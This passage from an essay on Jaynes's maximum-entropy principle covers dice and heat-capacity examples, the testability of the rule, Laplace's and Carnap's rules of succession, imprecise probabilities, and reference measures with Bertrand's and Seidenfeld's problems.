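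Two simple physical ideas account for nearly all of the misfit, which is impressive. But Jaynes took both averages from the tosses he was trying to explain, and he settled on the long direction after seeing which faces were rare. The calculation therefore suggests a hypothesis about the die but doesn't test it. Measuring the die with callipers would test it, as would tossing it another 20,000 times to see whether the same probabilities still fit.

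### Heat capacities and energy levels

Jaynes thought physicists had already been through Mr. A's experience on a much larger scale. By 1900, they knew that Gibbs's canonical distribution, applied to classical mechanics, gave wrong values for heat capacity, the energy needed to warm something by one degree.

In classical mechanics, an atom's vibration along one direction in a crystal can have any energy. Under the canonical distribution its average energy is kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so its heat capacity is k at every temperature. But the heat capacity of real solids falls as they get colder, and diamond's is only about a quarter of the classical value even at room temperature.

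Now suppose that the vibration can have only the energies 0, ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on. With the average energy still the only constraint, the rule gives the nth level a probability proportional to exp(−nε/kT). Summing over the levels gives

average energy = ε / (exp(ε/kT) − 1)

and the rate at which this rises with temperature is

heat capacity = k x² eˣ / (eˣ − 1)², where x = ε/kT

When kT equals ε, the heat capacity is 0.92k, close to the classical value. When kT is a fifth of ε, it is 0.17k, because the first energy step is so large relative to kT that most vibrations stay at their lowest level.

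In Jaynes's account, the measured entropies of real systems were always lower than the classical prediction, just as Mr. B's entropy is lower than Mr. A's. Physicists concluded that nature must be subject to a constraint missing from classical mechanics. The constraint was that the possible energies are discrete, which Max Planck found for radiation, Albert Einstein and Peter Debye for solids, and Niels Bohr for single atoms. Jaynes wrote that the first clues to quantum theory therefore came from an apparently unsuccessful use of maximum entropy.

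The history fits the story of Mr. A only loosely. Mr. A has too few averages but the right list of possible outcomes, whereas the physicists of 1900 had the wrong list, because classical mechanics allows energies between the actual levels. Jaynes had said in 1957 that the list of states comes from physics, and on that view the failure refuted the physics but not the inference.

The example doesn't favour the ignorance reading either. Boltzmann's argument about a small system in a large environment leads to the same canonical distribution without referring to anyone's knowledge, so it gives the same wrong heat capacities and the same clue. Jaynes conceded that Gibbs never clearly explained his choice of distribution, which suggests that physicists could learn from the failure without agreeing on what the probabilities meant. Van Enk also warns about reasoning from one example to the other,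 because statistical mechanics depends on physical properties that dice lack.

### Can any result count against the rule?

If every failure means that a constraint was missing, it is hard to see how any observation could count against the rule. A constraint that would have given the right answer always exists. Take any frequencies fᵢ, none of them zero, and require the average of log fᵢ to have the value it has under those frequencies. The rule then gives

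pᵢ ∝ exp(λ log fᵢ) = fᵢ^λ

and λ = 1 satisfies the constraint, so the rule returns the frequencies we started with. Shalizi mentions this trick, with the warning that it generally gives the wrong family of distributions. It also explains nothing, since it would work equally well for a die that behaved in the opposite way. Jaynes's constraints for Wolf's die are much better than that, because hollow spots and uneven sides should affect other dice too. But it was his knowledge of how people make dice that ruled out the empty constraints, and the rule would have accepted them.

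Jaynes replied by comparing maximum entropy with the standard theory of independent trials. A fair coin can produce any number of heads, so no result strictly contradicts that theory either. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000, we conclude that the coin wasn't fair or the tosses weren't independent, and we keep the formula. Jaynes therefore claimed for his own probabilities "just as much and just as little correspondence with frequencies" as for any others. In both cases, he wrote, it is up to the user to put all the relevant information into the equations, and the mathematics can't show whether they have done so.

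He was right that no run of heads can refute a theorem about probabilities. But a person who applies the formula to a coin also makes a claim about the coin, and 900 heads are strong evidence against that claim. Whether the die results refute Mr. A likewise depends on what he claimed about the die. If he claimed that the average is the only constraint at work, his model is as testable as the fair-coin model, and 500 sixes refute it just as thoroughly. However, he knew of only one constraint and had no information that it was the only one. If he claimed nothing beyond the average, no frequencies can refute him, but he also had no particular reason to expect the tosses to match his probabilities.

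Jaynes's reply therefore works if Mr. A goes beyond his information and makes a claim about the process, as the randomness reading does. A strict follower of the ignorance reading can say that the rule is a standard of reasoning, which we should no more expect to test by tossing dice than we would arithmetic. That is consistent, but if failed predictions don't count against the rule, successful ones can't count in its favour, so its record in physics is no evidence that it is the right way to reason. The case for it then rests on arguments like Shore and Johnson's.

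We can still test the rule as a policy by checking whether people who know only a few averages predict better with it than with a rival. It can be hard to tell, as Wolf's die shows. Given only the average number of spots, maximising Shannon's entropy gives a chi-squared of 199, while maximising 1 − Σ p² gives 204. Both methods do badly, and they hardly differ for a die this close to fair.

### Testing as a Bayesian

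Shalizi credits Jaynes with seeing that he had to test his models, but thinks his tests are inconsistent with his Bayesianism. A Bayesian assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list, and data shift probability from some hypotheses to others. But a chi-squared test can reject a hypothesis without an alternative. The test depends on how often the hypothesis would lead to counts at least as far from its predictions as the observed ones, and most of those counts never occurred. This charge of inconsistency is serious because Jaynes had objected to orthodox methods on the grounds that they can give different verdicts on identical data, depending on what else might have happened.

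Much of his analysis can be put in Bayesian form, though. *Wolf's Dice* compares two models of the white die. In one the die is fair, and in the other its chances are unknown, with every possible set of chances equally probable beforehand. The probability of Wolf's counts is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ under the first model and 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ under the second. If each model starts with a probability of one half, the counts reduce the probability that the die is fair to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

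In this scheme, half the value of chi-squared is approximately the logarithm of the factor by which the best-fitting set of chances makes the data more probable than the model under test does. That factor is about 10⁵⁹ for the fair die but only about 110 for the die with two imperfections. So if the tosses are independent, the data could raise the odds of any third defect against Jaynes's two-imperfection solution by a factor of at most about 110. A Bayesian who considered a third defect unlikely to begin with could reasonably have stopped where Jaynes did.

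This doesn't cover how Jaynes noticed the rare threes and fours and thought of the die's shape, because Bayes' theorem can only revise the probability of hypotheses already on the list. One possible defense is that nobody can list every hypothesis in advance, and that a large chi-squared is a useful sign that the list is too short. That defense seems sensible, but making it means accepting Shalizi's point that part of Jaynes's reasoning was outside the Bayesian scheme.

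### When the average is improbable

The frequencies in Wolf's tosses were at least close to the average the model predicted. In the random-network models that Shalizi objects to, the average lies between two peaks of the distribution and is "deeply improbable".

For example, suppose a researcher studies a large social network. Half the people are linked to 70% of the others and the other half to 30%, so half of all possible links exist. The researcher also records how often two possible links that share a person both exist. This is 0.7², or 49%, for the popular people and 0.3², or 9%, for the rest, so the average is 29%. The researcher then applies the maximum-entropy rule with the two averages, 50% and 29%, as constraints.

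A distribution over networks that resemble the real one, with a popular half and an unpopular half, can satisfy both constraints with an entropy of up to about 0.51 nats per possible link. But the constraints only concern averages over the whole distribution, so it could instead put half its probability on networks in which each link exists independently with probability 0.3, and half on networks in which that probability is 0.7. The two averages are again 50% and 29%, and the entropy is higher, at about 0.61 nats per possible link. For a large network, the rule's solution is essentially this mixture. Almost every network it produces has close to 30% or close to 70% of the possible links, and everyone in it is about equally popular, so a network like the real one would almost never occur.

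Jaynes would not have relied on 50% as a prediction, given his advice about spread, because the share of links has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. He could also treat the mismatch as a clue and add each person's number of links as a constraint, which would bring back the popular and unpopular halves.

But the researcher knew those numbers from the start. The mixture suits someone who knows only that two quantities average 50% and 29% over many networks. Someone who has counted the links in one network knows that exactly half of the possible links exist, and constraining only the average discards some of that knowledge. (Whether an observed figure may be used as an expected value at all is a separate question about Bayesian updating.) Defenders of the ignorance reading can therefore reject the result on the ground that the constraints misstate what the researcher knew. Defenders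 of the randomness reading have to give up their claim about how the network formed, since whatever process made some people more popular than others was less random than the two averages allowed.

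## Not knowing a coin's bias and knowing that it is fair

A machine tosses the same coin in the same way every time. An inspector has studied it for years and knows that heads comes up half the time, in no pattern. A newcomer knows that both results are possible but has no idea whether the machine favours one of them. Both people give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, so their distributions for that toss have the same entropy of log 2, or one bit. Over a series of tosses, the newcomer's distribution has lower entropy than the inspector's, even though the newcomer seems far more ignorant.

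### Ten tosses

Ten tosses can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. The inspector gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024, so the entropy is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Applying the maximum-entropy rule to the sequences without any constraint gives the same distribution, which makes the tosses independent. Of the 2,048 equally probable sequences of eleven tosses, two begin with ten heads, and one of those ends with another head, so the probability of heads after ten heads is still 1/2.

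Suppose the newcomer considers every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally probable. This means being neutral about the bias rather than the sequence of tosses, a choice that needs its own defence. We can work out the consequences by putting random points on a line from 0 to 1, much as Thomas Bayes did with balls on a table in his essay of 1763. The first point, θ, marks the coin's chance of heads. Each toss is another random point, which counts as heads if it lands to the left of θ, so heads has a probability of θ.

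With ten tosses there are eleven points, and they are equally likely to fall in any order. The point θ is therefore equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of tosses up to 10 on its left, which means that each number of heads has a probability of 1/11. The sequences with r heads share this 1/11 equally, so each has the probability

P = r!(10 − r)!/11!

The entropy is the uncertainty about the number of heads, r, plus the average uncertainty about their order. The first part is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. The second is the average of log₂(10!/(r!(10 − r)!)) over the eleven values of r, or 4.99 bits. Together they come to 8.45 bits.

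Now suppose that all ten tosses were heads. Then θ lies to the right of the other ten points. These eleven points leave twelve gaps, counting the two ends of the line, and an eleventh toss is equally likely to land in any of them. It is tails only if it lands in the gap to the right of θ, so heads has a probability of 11/12. After r heads in n tosses, r + 1 of the n + 2 gaps are to the left of θ, which gives

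P(next toss is heads) = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) describes it as the classical attempt to reduce certain forms of inductive inference to pure probability, and notes that Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed it.

| | Inspector | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| First toss is heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All ten tosses are heads | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
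| One particular sequence with five heads | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 |
| Entropy of ten tosses | 10 bits | 8.45 bits |
| Next toss is heads after ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |

### Uncertain about what?

The newcomer's lower entropy is correct, because someone who expects the tosses to resemble each other is less uncertain about the whole series. After one head, the newcomer gives another head a probability of 2/3, so the uncertainty about the second toss is 0.918 bits instead of 1 bit. It falls to an average of 0.78 bits for the tenth toss. The inspector has nothing left to learn from the results and faces 1 bit of uncertainty on every toss.

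The newcomer's extra ignorance is about the coin. Suppose the chance of heads must be a whole number of percent, with all 101 values equally probable. The newcomer then has 6.66 bits of uncertainty about the bias. Learning the bias would still leave an average of 7.14 bits of uncertainty about ten tosses, so the newcomer's entropy for the bias and the tosses together is 13.8 bits. The inspector, who already knows the bias, still has 10 bits. But the newcomer's total depends on how finely we divide the possible biases. With only eleven possible biases, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, it would be 9.9 bits.

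So entropy can still measure ignorance, provided we say what the ignorance is about. The maximum-entropy rule is harder to defend. If the newcomer applies it to the sequences, they get the inspector's distribution, which implies that no run of results, however long, gives any information about the next toss. That is a strong assumption about an unfamiliar coin, so it is hard to describe the rule as assuming the least. The randomness reading avoids this problem, because a fair coin is the most random coin possible and 10 bits describes it correctly.

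### The poorly informed robot

Jaynes knew that a uniform distribution over sequences rules out learning from earlier trials. In his posthumous book *Probability Theory* (2003), he imagines a robot that reasons strictly by his rules. The chapter on repetitive experiments includes a "poorly informed" version, which knows only how many trials there will be and what results each can have. It gives every sequence the same probability, so its expectations for the next trial never change.

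The robot's behaviour is easier to accept if the trials are not tosses of one coin. Suppose somebody asks us ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain river floods in spring and whether a certain composer had a sister. If we know nothing about any of them, all 1,024 sets of answers seem equally probable, and learning that the first nine answers are "yes" gives us little reason to expect a tenth "yes". The newcomer, however, knows that one machine is tossing one coin. On this view, his entropy is 1.55 bits lower than the robot's because he knows more.

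This is a good reply, and it fits Jaynes's 1968 explanation of why trials come out independent. But the maximum-entropy rule can't use the newcomer's knowledge in the form he has it. He knows that the order of the tosses doesn't matter and that some unknown bias may affect them all. The inspector's distribution satisfies both conditions, since it also ignores order and the bias could be exactly one half. Maximising entropy over the sequences under only those conditions gives independent tosses again. To make the robot learn, we have to either add a number or apply the rule to the biases instead of the sequences. The number could be a probability of 2/3 that two tosses match, as it is when all biases are equally probable, but the newcomer has no such number. And nothing in the rule requires us to apply it to the biases.

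The clerk with the parcels had good reason not to treat one property as evidence about the other. But when we toss an unfamiliar coin twice, we want the first result to be evidence about the second. If we treat every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of two heads is 1/3, rather than the 1/4 we would assign if we knew the coin was fair.

### Ten thousand kangaroos

Jaynes examined the problem at length in *Monkeys, Kangaroos, and N* (1986). The kangaroos come from Steve Gull's joke problem about the joint distribution of being left-handed and drinking Foster's beer, and N is the number of kangaroos. Timm (2025) explains in *Kangaroos, Foster's, and E.T. Jaynes* that when N is large, the simplest maximum-entropy prior concentrates heavily on a narrow range of values for the unknown proportions.

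Handedness alone shows how confident a uniform prior can make us. If we know nothing about 10,000 kangaroos and treat every assignment of left and right as equally probable, the share of left-handers has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. We would be about 95% sure that between 49% and 51% of them are left-handed. For a million kangaroos, the range would be ten times narrower. Timm cites field observations in which 68% of eastern grey kangaroos and 80% of red kangaroos were left-handed. Under this prior, either figure would be almost impossible in a population of 10,000.

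Timm suggests that our intuition about the proportions may be wrong, or that we may have information we forgot to include. Kangaroos share genes and surroundings, so one animal's handedness is likely to be evidence about another's. Jaynes adds such information to the prior step by step, beginning with the fact that kangaroos are indivisible, which limits the answers to whole numbers.

Timm likes this procedure but would not stop at a maximum-entropy prior. He prefers priors informative enough to rule out unreasonable values but not sensible ones, and he uses maximum entropy as a baseline to see what such a prior adds. This is a much more modest role than Jaynes gave the rule in 1957. It also makes the user's judgement essential, because the user has to recognise that the first answer is absurd.

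### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had encountered the non-learning distribution in a different way. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he looked for a logic of induction that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. He started with complete descriptions of a small world. For ten tosses, these are the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. He then considered two ways of weighting them.

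Carnap's measure m† gives every complete description the same weight. His measure m* gives equal weight to every structure, meaning the number of individuals of each kind regardless of which ones they are, and then divides each structure's weight equally among the descriptions that share it. For ten tosses, m* gives each number of heads a weight of 1/11, so it is the newcomer's distribution and leads to Laplace's rule. Carnap rejected m† because adopting it would mean never letting past experience influence our expectations, which contradicts the basic idea of inductive reasoning.

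Carnap and Jaynes agreed about the mathematics of m†, but Carnap considered it a bad logic of induction, while Jaynes considered it the right distribution for someone with very little information. Carnap's objection is persuasive for tosses of one coin, where we think learning ought to be possible, but m* allows learning even between unrelated cases. If we applied it to the ten unrelated questions, nine "yes" answers about rivers and composers would raise the probability of a tenth to 10/11. Neither measure suits every problem, which supports Jaynes's view that the choice depends on what we know about how the cases are connected.

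Two years later, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap treated the two measures as members of a larger family. With two possible results, the probability of heads after r heads in n tosses is

(r + λ/2)/(n + λ)

where λ is a number that we choose and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier of the same name. The larger λ is, the more slowly we learn. It works as though we had already seen λ tosses, half of them heads.

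| λ | Next toss is heads after ten heads | Entropy of ten tosses (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.917 | 8.45 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 9.94 |
| Infinite (m†) | 0.5 | 10 |

All four rows give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. At λ = 0, we are certain after one toss that all the others will match it, so only the first toss is uncertain. Maximising entropy within this family means choosing an infinite λ and learning nothing from the tosses. The newcomer's lack of information also gives no reason to prefer λ = 2 to λ = 3 or λ = 20, because choosing λ means taking a view on how informative each toss will be.

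### The penny and life on Mars

Jaynes returned to the problem in a later chapter of his book, where he asks the reader to examine a penny carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and give a probability that it will land heads. The answer is 1/2. Jaynes would also have given a probability of about 1/2 that there was once life on Mars. But one new fact about Mars might change that probability completely, while five tails in a row would not change his probability for the penny.

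To represent this difference, he introduced a set of propositions A_p, one for each number p between 0 and 1. Let A be "the next toss is heads". The proposition A_p then says that the probability of A is p, whatever else one may have learned. In symbols,

P(A | A_p, E) = p

for any other evidence E. A reasoner spreads credence over these propositions according to a density g(p), and the ordinary probability of A is the average

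P(A) = ∫ p g(p) dp

For the penny, g is a narrow peak at 1/2, while for Mars it is broad. Both averages are 1/2, so the difference affects the probability only when new evidence arrives. To account for evidence F, we multiply g(p) by P(F | A_p) and rescale the result to add up to 1. This can move the average a long way if g is broad, but hardly moves a sufficiently narrow peak. With a flat g and five tails, the probability of heads falls to 1/7, as Laplace's rule requires. Jaynes also noted the practical advantage that a robot that stores g can forget the individual pieces of evidence behind it.

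*The Ap distribution*, an explanation for readers of Jaynes's book, calls A_p "a fairly strange proposition" and describes the method as giving a probability about a probability. Jaynes had denied doing this in 1986. He said that the numbers merely label different hypotheses, and that it is convenient to label each hypothesis with the probability it assigns.

That answers the worry about infinite levels of probability, but we still need to know what the hypotheses are about. For someone who believes in chances, A_0.7 can mean that the coin's chance of heads is 0.7. Jaynes rejected such chances, but for a coin he can use the share of heads in a very long series instead. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if our probabilities for an unlimited series of tosses don't depend on their order, they behave exactly like an average over possible long-run frequencies, whether or not the coin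 has a chance of its own. Life on Mars is harder to treat this way because there is only one Mars. The density g there seems to summarise how ready we are to change our minds.

The method shows that a single distribution can distinguish the newcomer from the inspector, as long as it covers more than the next toss. It does not show whether a flat g expresses ignorance.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton holds that we may introduce precise probabilities only if facts about the situation are precise enough to support them. Otherwise we risk results that are "merely artefacts" of a logic unsuited to the problem. In his example, one of the oldest uses of Laplace's rule, Laplace took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He derived these odds from the number of days and the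 assumption that all biases are equally probable, without any astronomy. Laplace added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), Norton went further and argued that no probability distribution can express complete ignorance. If we know nothing about a proposition, we know nothing about its negation either, so both should get the same probability, which has to be 1/2. But exactly one of these three claims about the coin is true: its chance of heads is below one third, between one third and two thirds, or above two thirds. If we are completely ignorant about each claim, each should get 1/2, but their probabilities would then add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

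The conflict arises because the probabilities of a claim and its negation add to one, so a low probability for one forces a high probability for the other. The scale therefore runs from disbelief to belief, with no separate value for the absence of evidence. For example, the flat distribution over biases gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the chance of heads is below 0.9, and someone willing to bet at nine to one on that claim has a definite opinion. Norton proposes instead that complete ignorance gives every proposition that could be either true or false the same value, which is not a probability and does not add as probabilities do.

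Objective Bayesians can reject the first step. When we know that exactly one of three claims is true, the negation of any one of them covers two possibilities, so we are not in the same position towards a claim and its negation. Norton can answer that counting possibilities matters only if each one deserves some weight, and a completely ignorant person has no evidence for those weights.

Norton's argument seems right about complete ignorance, but few people who use probability are in that state. Under his proposal, "the next toss is heads" and "at least one of the next thousand tosses is heads" get the same value if we know nothing about the coin. The newcomer knows that the second must be true whenever the first is, and would surely bet on the second if the prizes were equal. He needs a way to compare the two claims that doesn't require more precision than he has.

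### Sets of probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley developed such a method in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He represented a person's opinion by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose a ticket is worth £1 if the coin lands heads. The set's lowest probability of heads is the most, in pounds, that the person would pay for the ticket, and its highest is the least they would sell it for. The inspector's two prices are both 50p. A newcomer who knows nothing might have prices of 0 and £1, and so would neither buy nor sell at any price in between.

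This expresses the difference between the two people directly, even for a single toss. It also offers another answer to Jaynes's die problem. If we know only that the average should be 4.5, the probability of a six can be anything from 0, when only fours and fives come up, to 0.7, when all the other throws are ones. Walley's method lets us give that range as the answer, while the maximum-entropy rule picks one distribution, which gives a six a probability of 0.347.

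But a set can be too large to learn from. Suppose that the newcomer's set contains every distribution over the possible biases. Some of its members are almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.001, and ten heads barely change their predictions. After any number of heads, the probability of another still ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. Walley therefore recommended a smaller set. In a model he published in 1996, the probability of heads after r heads in n tosses lies between

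r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s)

for a fixed number s. Before any tosses the range is from 0 to 1. After ten heads, with s = 2, it runs from 0.83 to 1, and Laplace's 11/12 is exactly in the middle. The number s works like Carnap's λ, since it determines how fast the newcomer learns. Walley's model no longer makes the newcomer commit to a probability for the first toss, but it still has to assume a speed of learning.

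Sets also behave oddly when evidence connects something known with something unknown. Suppose we toss a fair coin and an unfamiliar coin out of sight, and a friend reports only that they landed the same way up. If the unfamiliar coin has a probability x of heads, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is now

½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x

For the newcomer, x could be anything from 0 to 1, so the friend's report has turned a precise 1/2 for the fair coin into a complete lack of opinion. A report that the coins landed differently would have done the same. Defenders of sets accept this, because the report ties the fair coin's result to a coin we know nothing about. Still, it is uncomfortable to know in advance that either report will leave us with no opinion.

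Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) raises a decision problem involving two bets. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 0 to 1 may reject each bet when it is offered and miss that profit. They could avoid this by planning for both bets together. Elga asks why having rejected the first bet should change how they evaluate the second, if their opinions and prospects are otherwise the same.

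### Williamson's reply

Jon Williamson defends single probabilities without claiming that they represent all of a person's evidence. His *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) requires credences to obey the axioms of probability, fit the evidence about chances, and otherwise come as close as possible to treating all the basic possibilities equally. The last requirement usually amounts to maximising entropy. On this view, the inspector and the newcomer can both have a credence of 1/2 in heads despite having very different evidence. A credence guides action, and we can describe the evidence behind it separately.

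Williamson also has an answer to Carnap's complaint about learning. In *Lectures on Inductive Logic* (2017), the newcomer learns by using the observed frequency to narrow down the chance, and then choosing the most even-handed credence that remains. After ten heads in ten tosses, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of heads runs from 0.69 to 1. The value closest to 1/2 is 0.69, so that becomes the newcomer's credence in another head. The inspector already knows the chance and stays at 1/2. (Moving to 0.69 when the original distribution gave 1/2 for the same evidence conflicts with the usual Bayesian rule for updating.)

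The newcomer's credence now depends on the confidence level. At 99%, the interval begins at 0.59, and the credence is 0.59 too. Williamson can defend a particular level by asking how much risk of error a person should accept, but the answer depends on more than what the newcomer knows about the coin, as does the choice of λ or s.

He justifies even-handed credences mainly by appeal to caution, because extreme credences tend to lead people into risky actions. A credence of 1/2 is cautious for a single toss of an unfamiliar coin, but treating all sequences of ten tosses equally gives ten heads a probability of 1/1,024, which is extreme. The newcomer should then be willing to bet £1,000 to win £1 that the ten tosses won't all be heads, with an expected profit of about 2p. If all biases are equally probable, the same bet has an expected loss of £90. Someone who doesn't know whether the machine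 favours heads would be reckless to accept it.

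## Where the starting distribution comes from

The newcomer at the coin-tossing machine got different answers depending on whether he treated the sequences or the possible biases as equally probable. Every continuous quantity raises the same difficulty. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that it is below 1.5. If all lengths are equally probable, the answer is 0.50. But the volume is between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a side of 1.5 gives a volume of 3.375, so if all volumes are equally probable, the answer is 2.375/7, or about 0.34. If all face areas are equally probable, it is about 0.42.

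The obvious way to extend entropy to a continuous quantity is to replace the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. But its value depends on whether x is the side or the volume:

| Equally probable | Side is below 1.5 | Entropy using the side | Entropy using the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 0.50 | 0 | 1.871 |
| All volumes | 0.34 | −0.070 | 1.946 |

For a cube of unknown size, the distribution that is uniform over side length has the greater entropy if we integrate over the side, and the one that is uniform over volume has the greater entropy if we integrate over the volume. The maximum-entropy rule's answer therefore depends on whether we describe the cube by its side or its volume.

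### Entropy relative to a measure

Jaynes pointed out in 1968 that nobody had derived this integral from anything. He went back to the discrete formula and asked what happens to it as the list of possibilities gets finer. Suppose that there are N possible values, packed more closely in some places than in others, so that their density near x is N m(x). A distribution with density p(x) gives each value near x a probability of about p(x)/(N m(x)), and its entropy is

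−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ≈ log N − ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

The term log N grows without limit, but it is the same for every distribution, so we can drop it and maximise

H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

The function m(x) is the reference measure, and H is minus the relative entropy of p with respect to m. If we switch from side to volume, p and m change by the same factor, so H stays the same. With a fixed average for some quantity f, the solution is

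p(x) = m(x) exp(λf(x))/Z

This makes the answer independent of the description once we have chosen m, but the rule doesn't determine m. With no constraint, λ is zero and the solution is p = m, so choosing the measure also chooses the distribution for someone who knows only the range. If we tried to find m by maximising its entropy, that entropy would need its own reference measure, and the solution would be that measure.

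Jaynes accepted this. He described m as the distribution that represents "complete ignorance" of x, and said the rule needed a separate method for finding it. When some statisticians dismissed the problem because nobody is ever completely ignorant, he replied that one might as well reject geometry because physical points don't exist.

### Changes that leave the problem the same

Jaynes looked for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. He required the same information always to lead to the same prior, so the measure must stay the same under those changes.

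In one of his examples, two observers want to estimate the rate of a random process, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. Their watches run at different speeds, so where the first observer writes the rate as r, the second writes r′ = qr. Call their distributions f(r) and g(r′). Both describe the same process, so they must agree about the probability of any small range of rates:

f(r) dr = g(r′) dr′, and therefore f(r) = q g(qr)

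If neither observer knows anything about the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function. Then f(r) = q f(qr) for every q. Setting r = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the measure is proportional to 1/r.

Under this measure, the probability of a range depends only on the ratio of its ends, so a rate between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 50 and 100. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already proposed 1/x for positive quantities, partly because it gives the same result for x as for any power of x. If we apply 1/x to the cube's side, the probability that the side is below 1.5 is log 1.5/log 2, or 0.585. Applying it to the volume gives the same probability, log 3.375/log 8.

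Jaynes accepted Jeffreys's measure, 1/x, but disagreed with his reason for it. He held that the measure applies when x sets a scale, and that being positive isn't enough. If x is a position on a line and we don't know where the zero is, shifting the zero should make no difference, and only the uniform measure is unchanged by every shift. Jaynes said that "complete ignorance" alone is too vague to determine a distribution. To represent ignorance about x in his sense, we also have to know what kind of quantity x is.

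The cube fits his argument imperfectly. Someone who knows that the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres knows a good deal about its scale, so doubling the unit changes the problem. To get 0.585, we have to imagine an earlier state in which we knew nothing about the scale, assign the measure 1/x, and then add the limits of 1 and 2 centimetres. Nobody could hold that earlier opinion, because its probabilities over all positive numbers add up to infinity. Jaynes called such a distribution a "pre-prior". He admitted that no real problem stays the same when the scale changes from an atom to a galaxy, but thought the reasoning still held over the range where we are ignorant.

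He applied the same method to an unknown chance of success, θ. He imagined a population whose members have read conflicting reports and so disagree about θ. A new piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor. If the population is totally confused, Jaynes argued, the evidence should leave the overall spread of opinion as it was. The logarithm of the odds then has a uniform measure, which makes the measure for θ proportional to

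1/(θ(1 − θ))

Under this measure, the probability of another success after r successes in n trials is r/n, provided there has been at least one success and one failure. Jaynes liked how the measure handles a jar of an unknown chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, we conclude that the rest will too, whereas Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving.

Carnap's formula also gives r/n when λ is zero. Maximising entropy over the sequences corresponds to an infinite λ, so two of Jaynes's ways of expressing ignorance are at opposite ends of Carnap's scale. He could say, as with the poorly informed robot, that they suit different states of knowledge.

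Jaynes kept Laplace's flat distribution for people who, like the newcomer, know that success and failure are both possible. He reasoned that observing one success and one failure turns 1/(θ(1 − θ)) into a flat distribution. But observing one of each provides more information than knowing that both are possible, which rules out only the chances 0 and 1. One of each in two trials is also strong evidence against a chance of 0.001, because a coin with that chance would give this result only about once in 500 pairs of tosses.

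### Facts about cubes or gaps in knowledge

On the randomness reading, the measure is a fact about how the cubes are made. If a factory saws them so that every length between 1 and 2 centimetres is equally likely, the right measure is uniform over length. If it pours wax into adjustable moulds so that every volume between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, the right measure is uniform over volume. We can find out which measure is right by measuring a few hundred cubes.

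On the ignorance reading, the measure is what remains when we set aside all our relevant knowledge. A customer who doesn't know how the factory works may be right to say 0.585 even if the factory saws its cubes. Measuring the cubes would give the customer new information, but it wouldn't show that the starting measure was wrong.

Jaynes thought his method could also predict frequencies. In a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, someone draws a straight line at random across a circle, and we want the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2 if we pick the line's distance from the centre uniformly, 1/3 if we pick two points uniformly on the circumference, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint uniformly inside the circle. Jaynes noted that the puzzle doesn't specify exactly where the circle is, so shifting it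 slightly shouldn't change the answer. Only 1/2 meets this requirement. He added that anyone who actually throws straws at a circle will almost certainly get this result, because getting any other consistently would take "microscopic" control.

That prediction is plausible for straws thrown from across a room, because they scatter over an area much larger than the circle and so are about equally likely to land at nearby positions. If a machine instead picks two points on the circumference with a spinner, the frequency will be 1/3, even if the puzzle's wording is the same. A defender of the randomness reading can therefore accept Jaynes's mathematics and attribute the symmetry to the way the straws are thrown.

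### Splitting one possibility into several

Jaynes expected no such trouble with discrete possibilities. He wrote in 1968 that he had not yet found a case where the rule failed for them, and that it might be the final solution to the discrete part of the problem. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld later objected that even for a die, the answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. *What You See Is What You Get* (Paris, 2014) describes Seidenfeld's example and replies to it.

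Seidenfeld considers a die that lands where an observer can see the top face and one or two of the side faces. He classifies the results by the number on top and by whether it is less than, equal to or greater than the total on the visible sides. A 1 on top is always less than the total, so it makes up one case. A 6 can be any of the three, so it makes up three cases. There are 14 cases: one for a 1, two each for a 2 and a 4, and three each for a 3, a 5 and a 6. If we know only that exactly one of the 14 will occur, the maximum-entropy rule gives each a probability of 1/14. A 1 then has a probability of 1/14 instead of 1/6, and a 6 has 3/14.

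The difference remains if we add Jaynes's constraint that the average is 4.5 to both calculations. With 14 cases, the rule gives a one a probability of 0.032 instead of the 0.054 it gets with six cases, and a six 0.331 instead of 0.347. It also makes a four less probable than a three, whereas with six cases the probability rises with each higher face.

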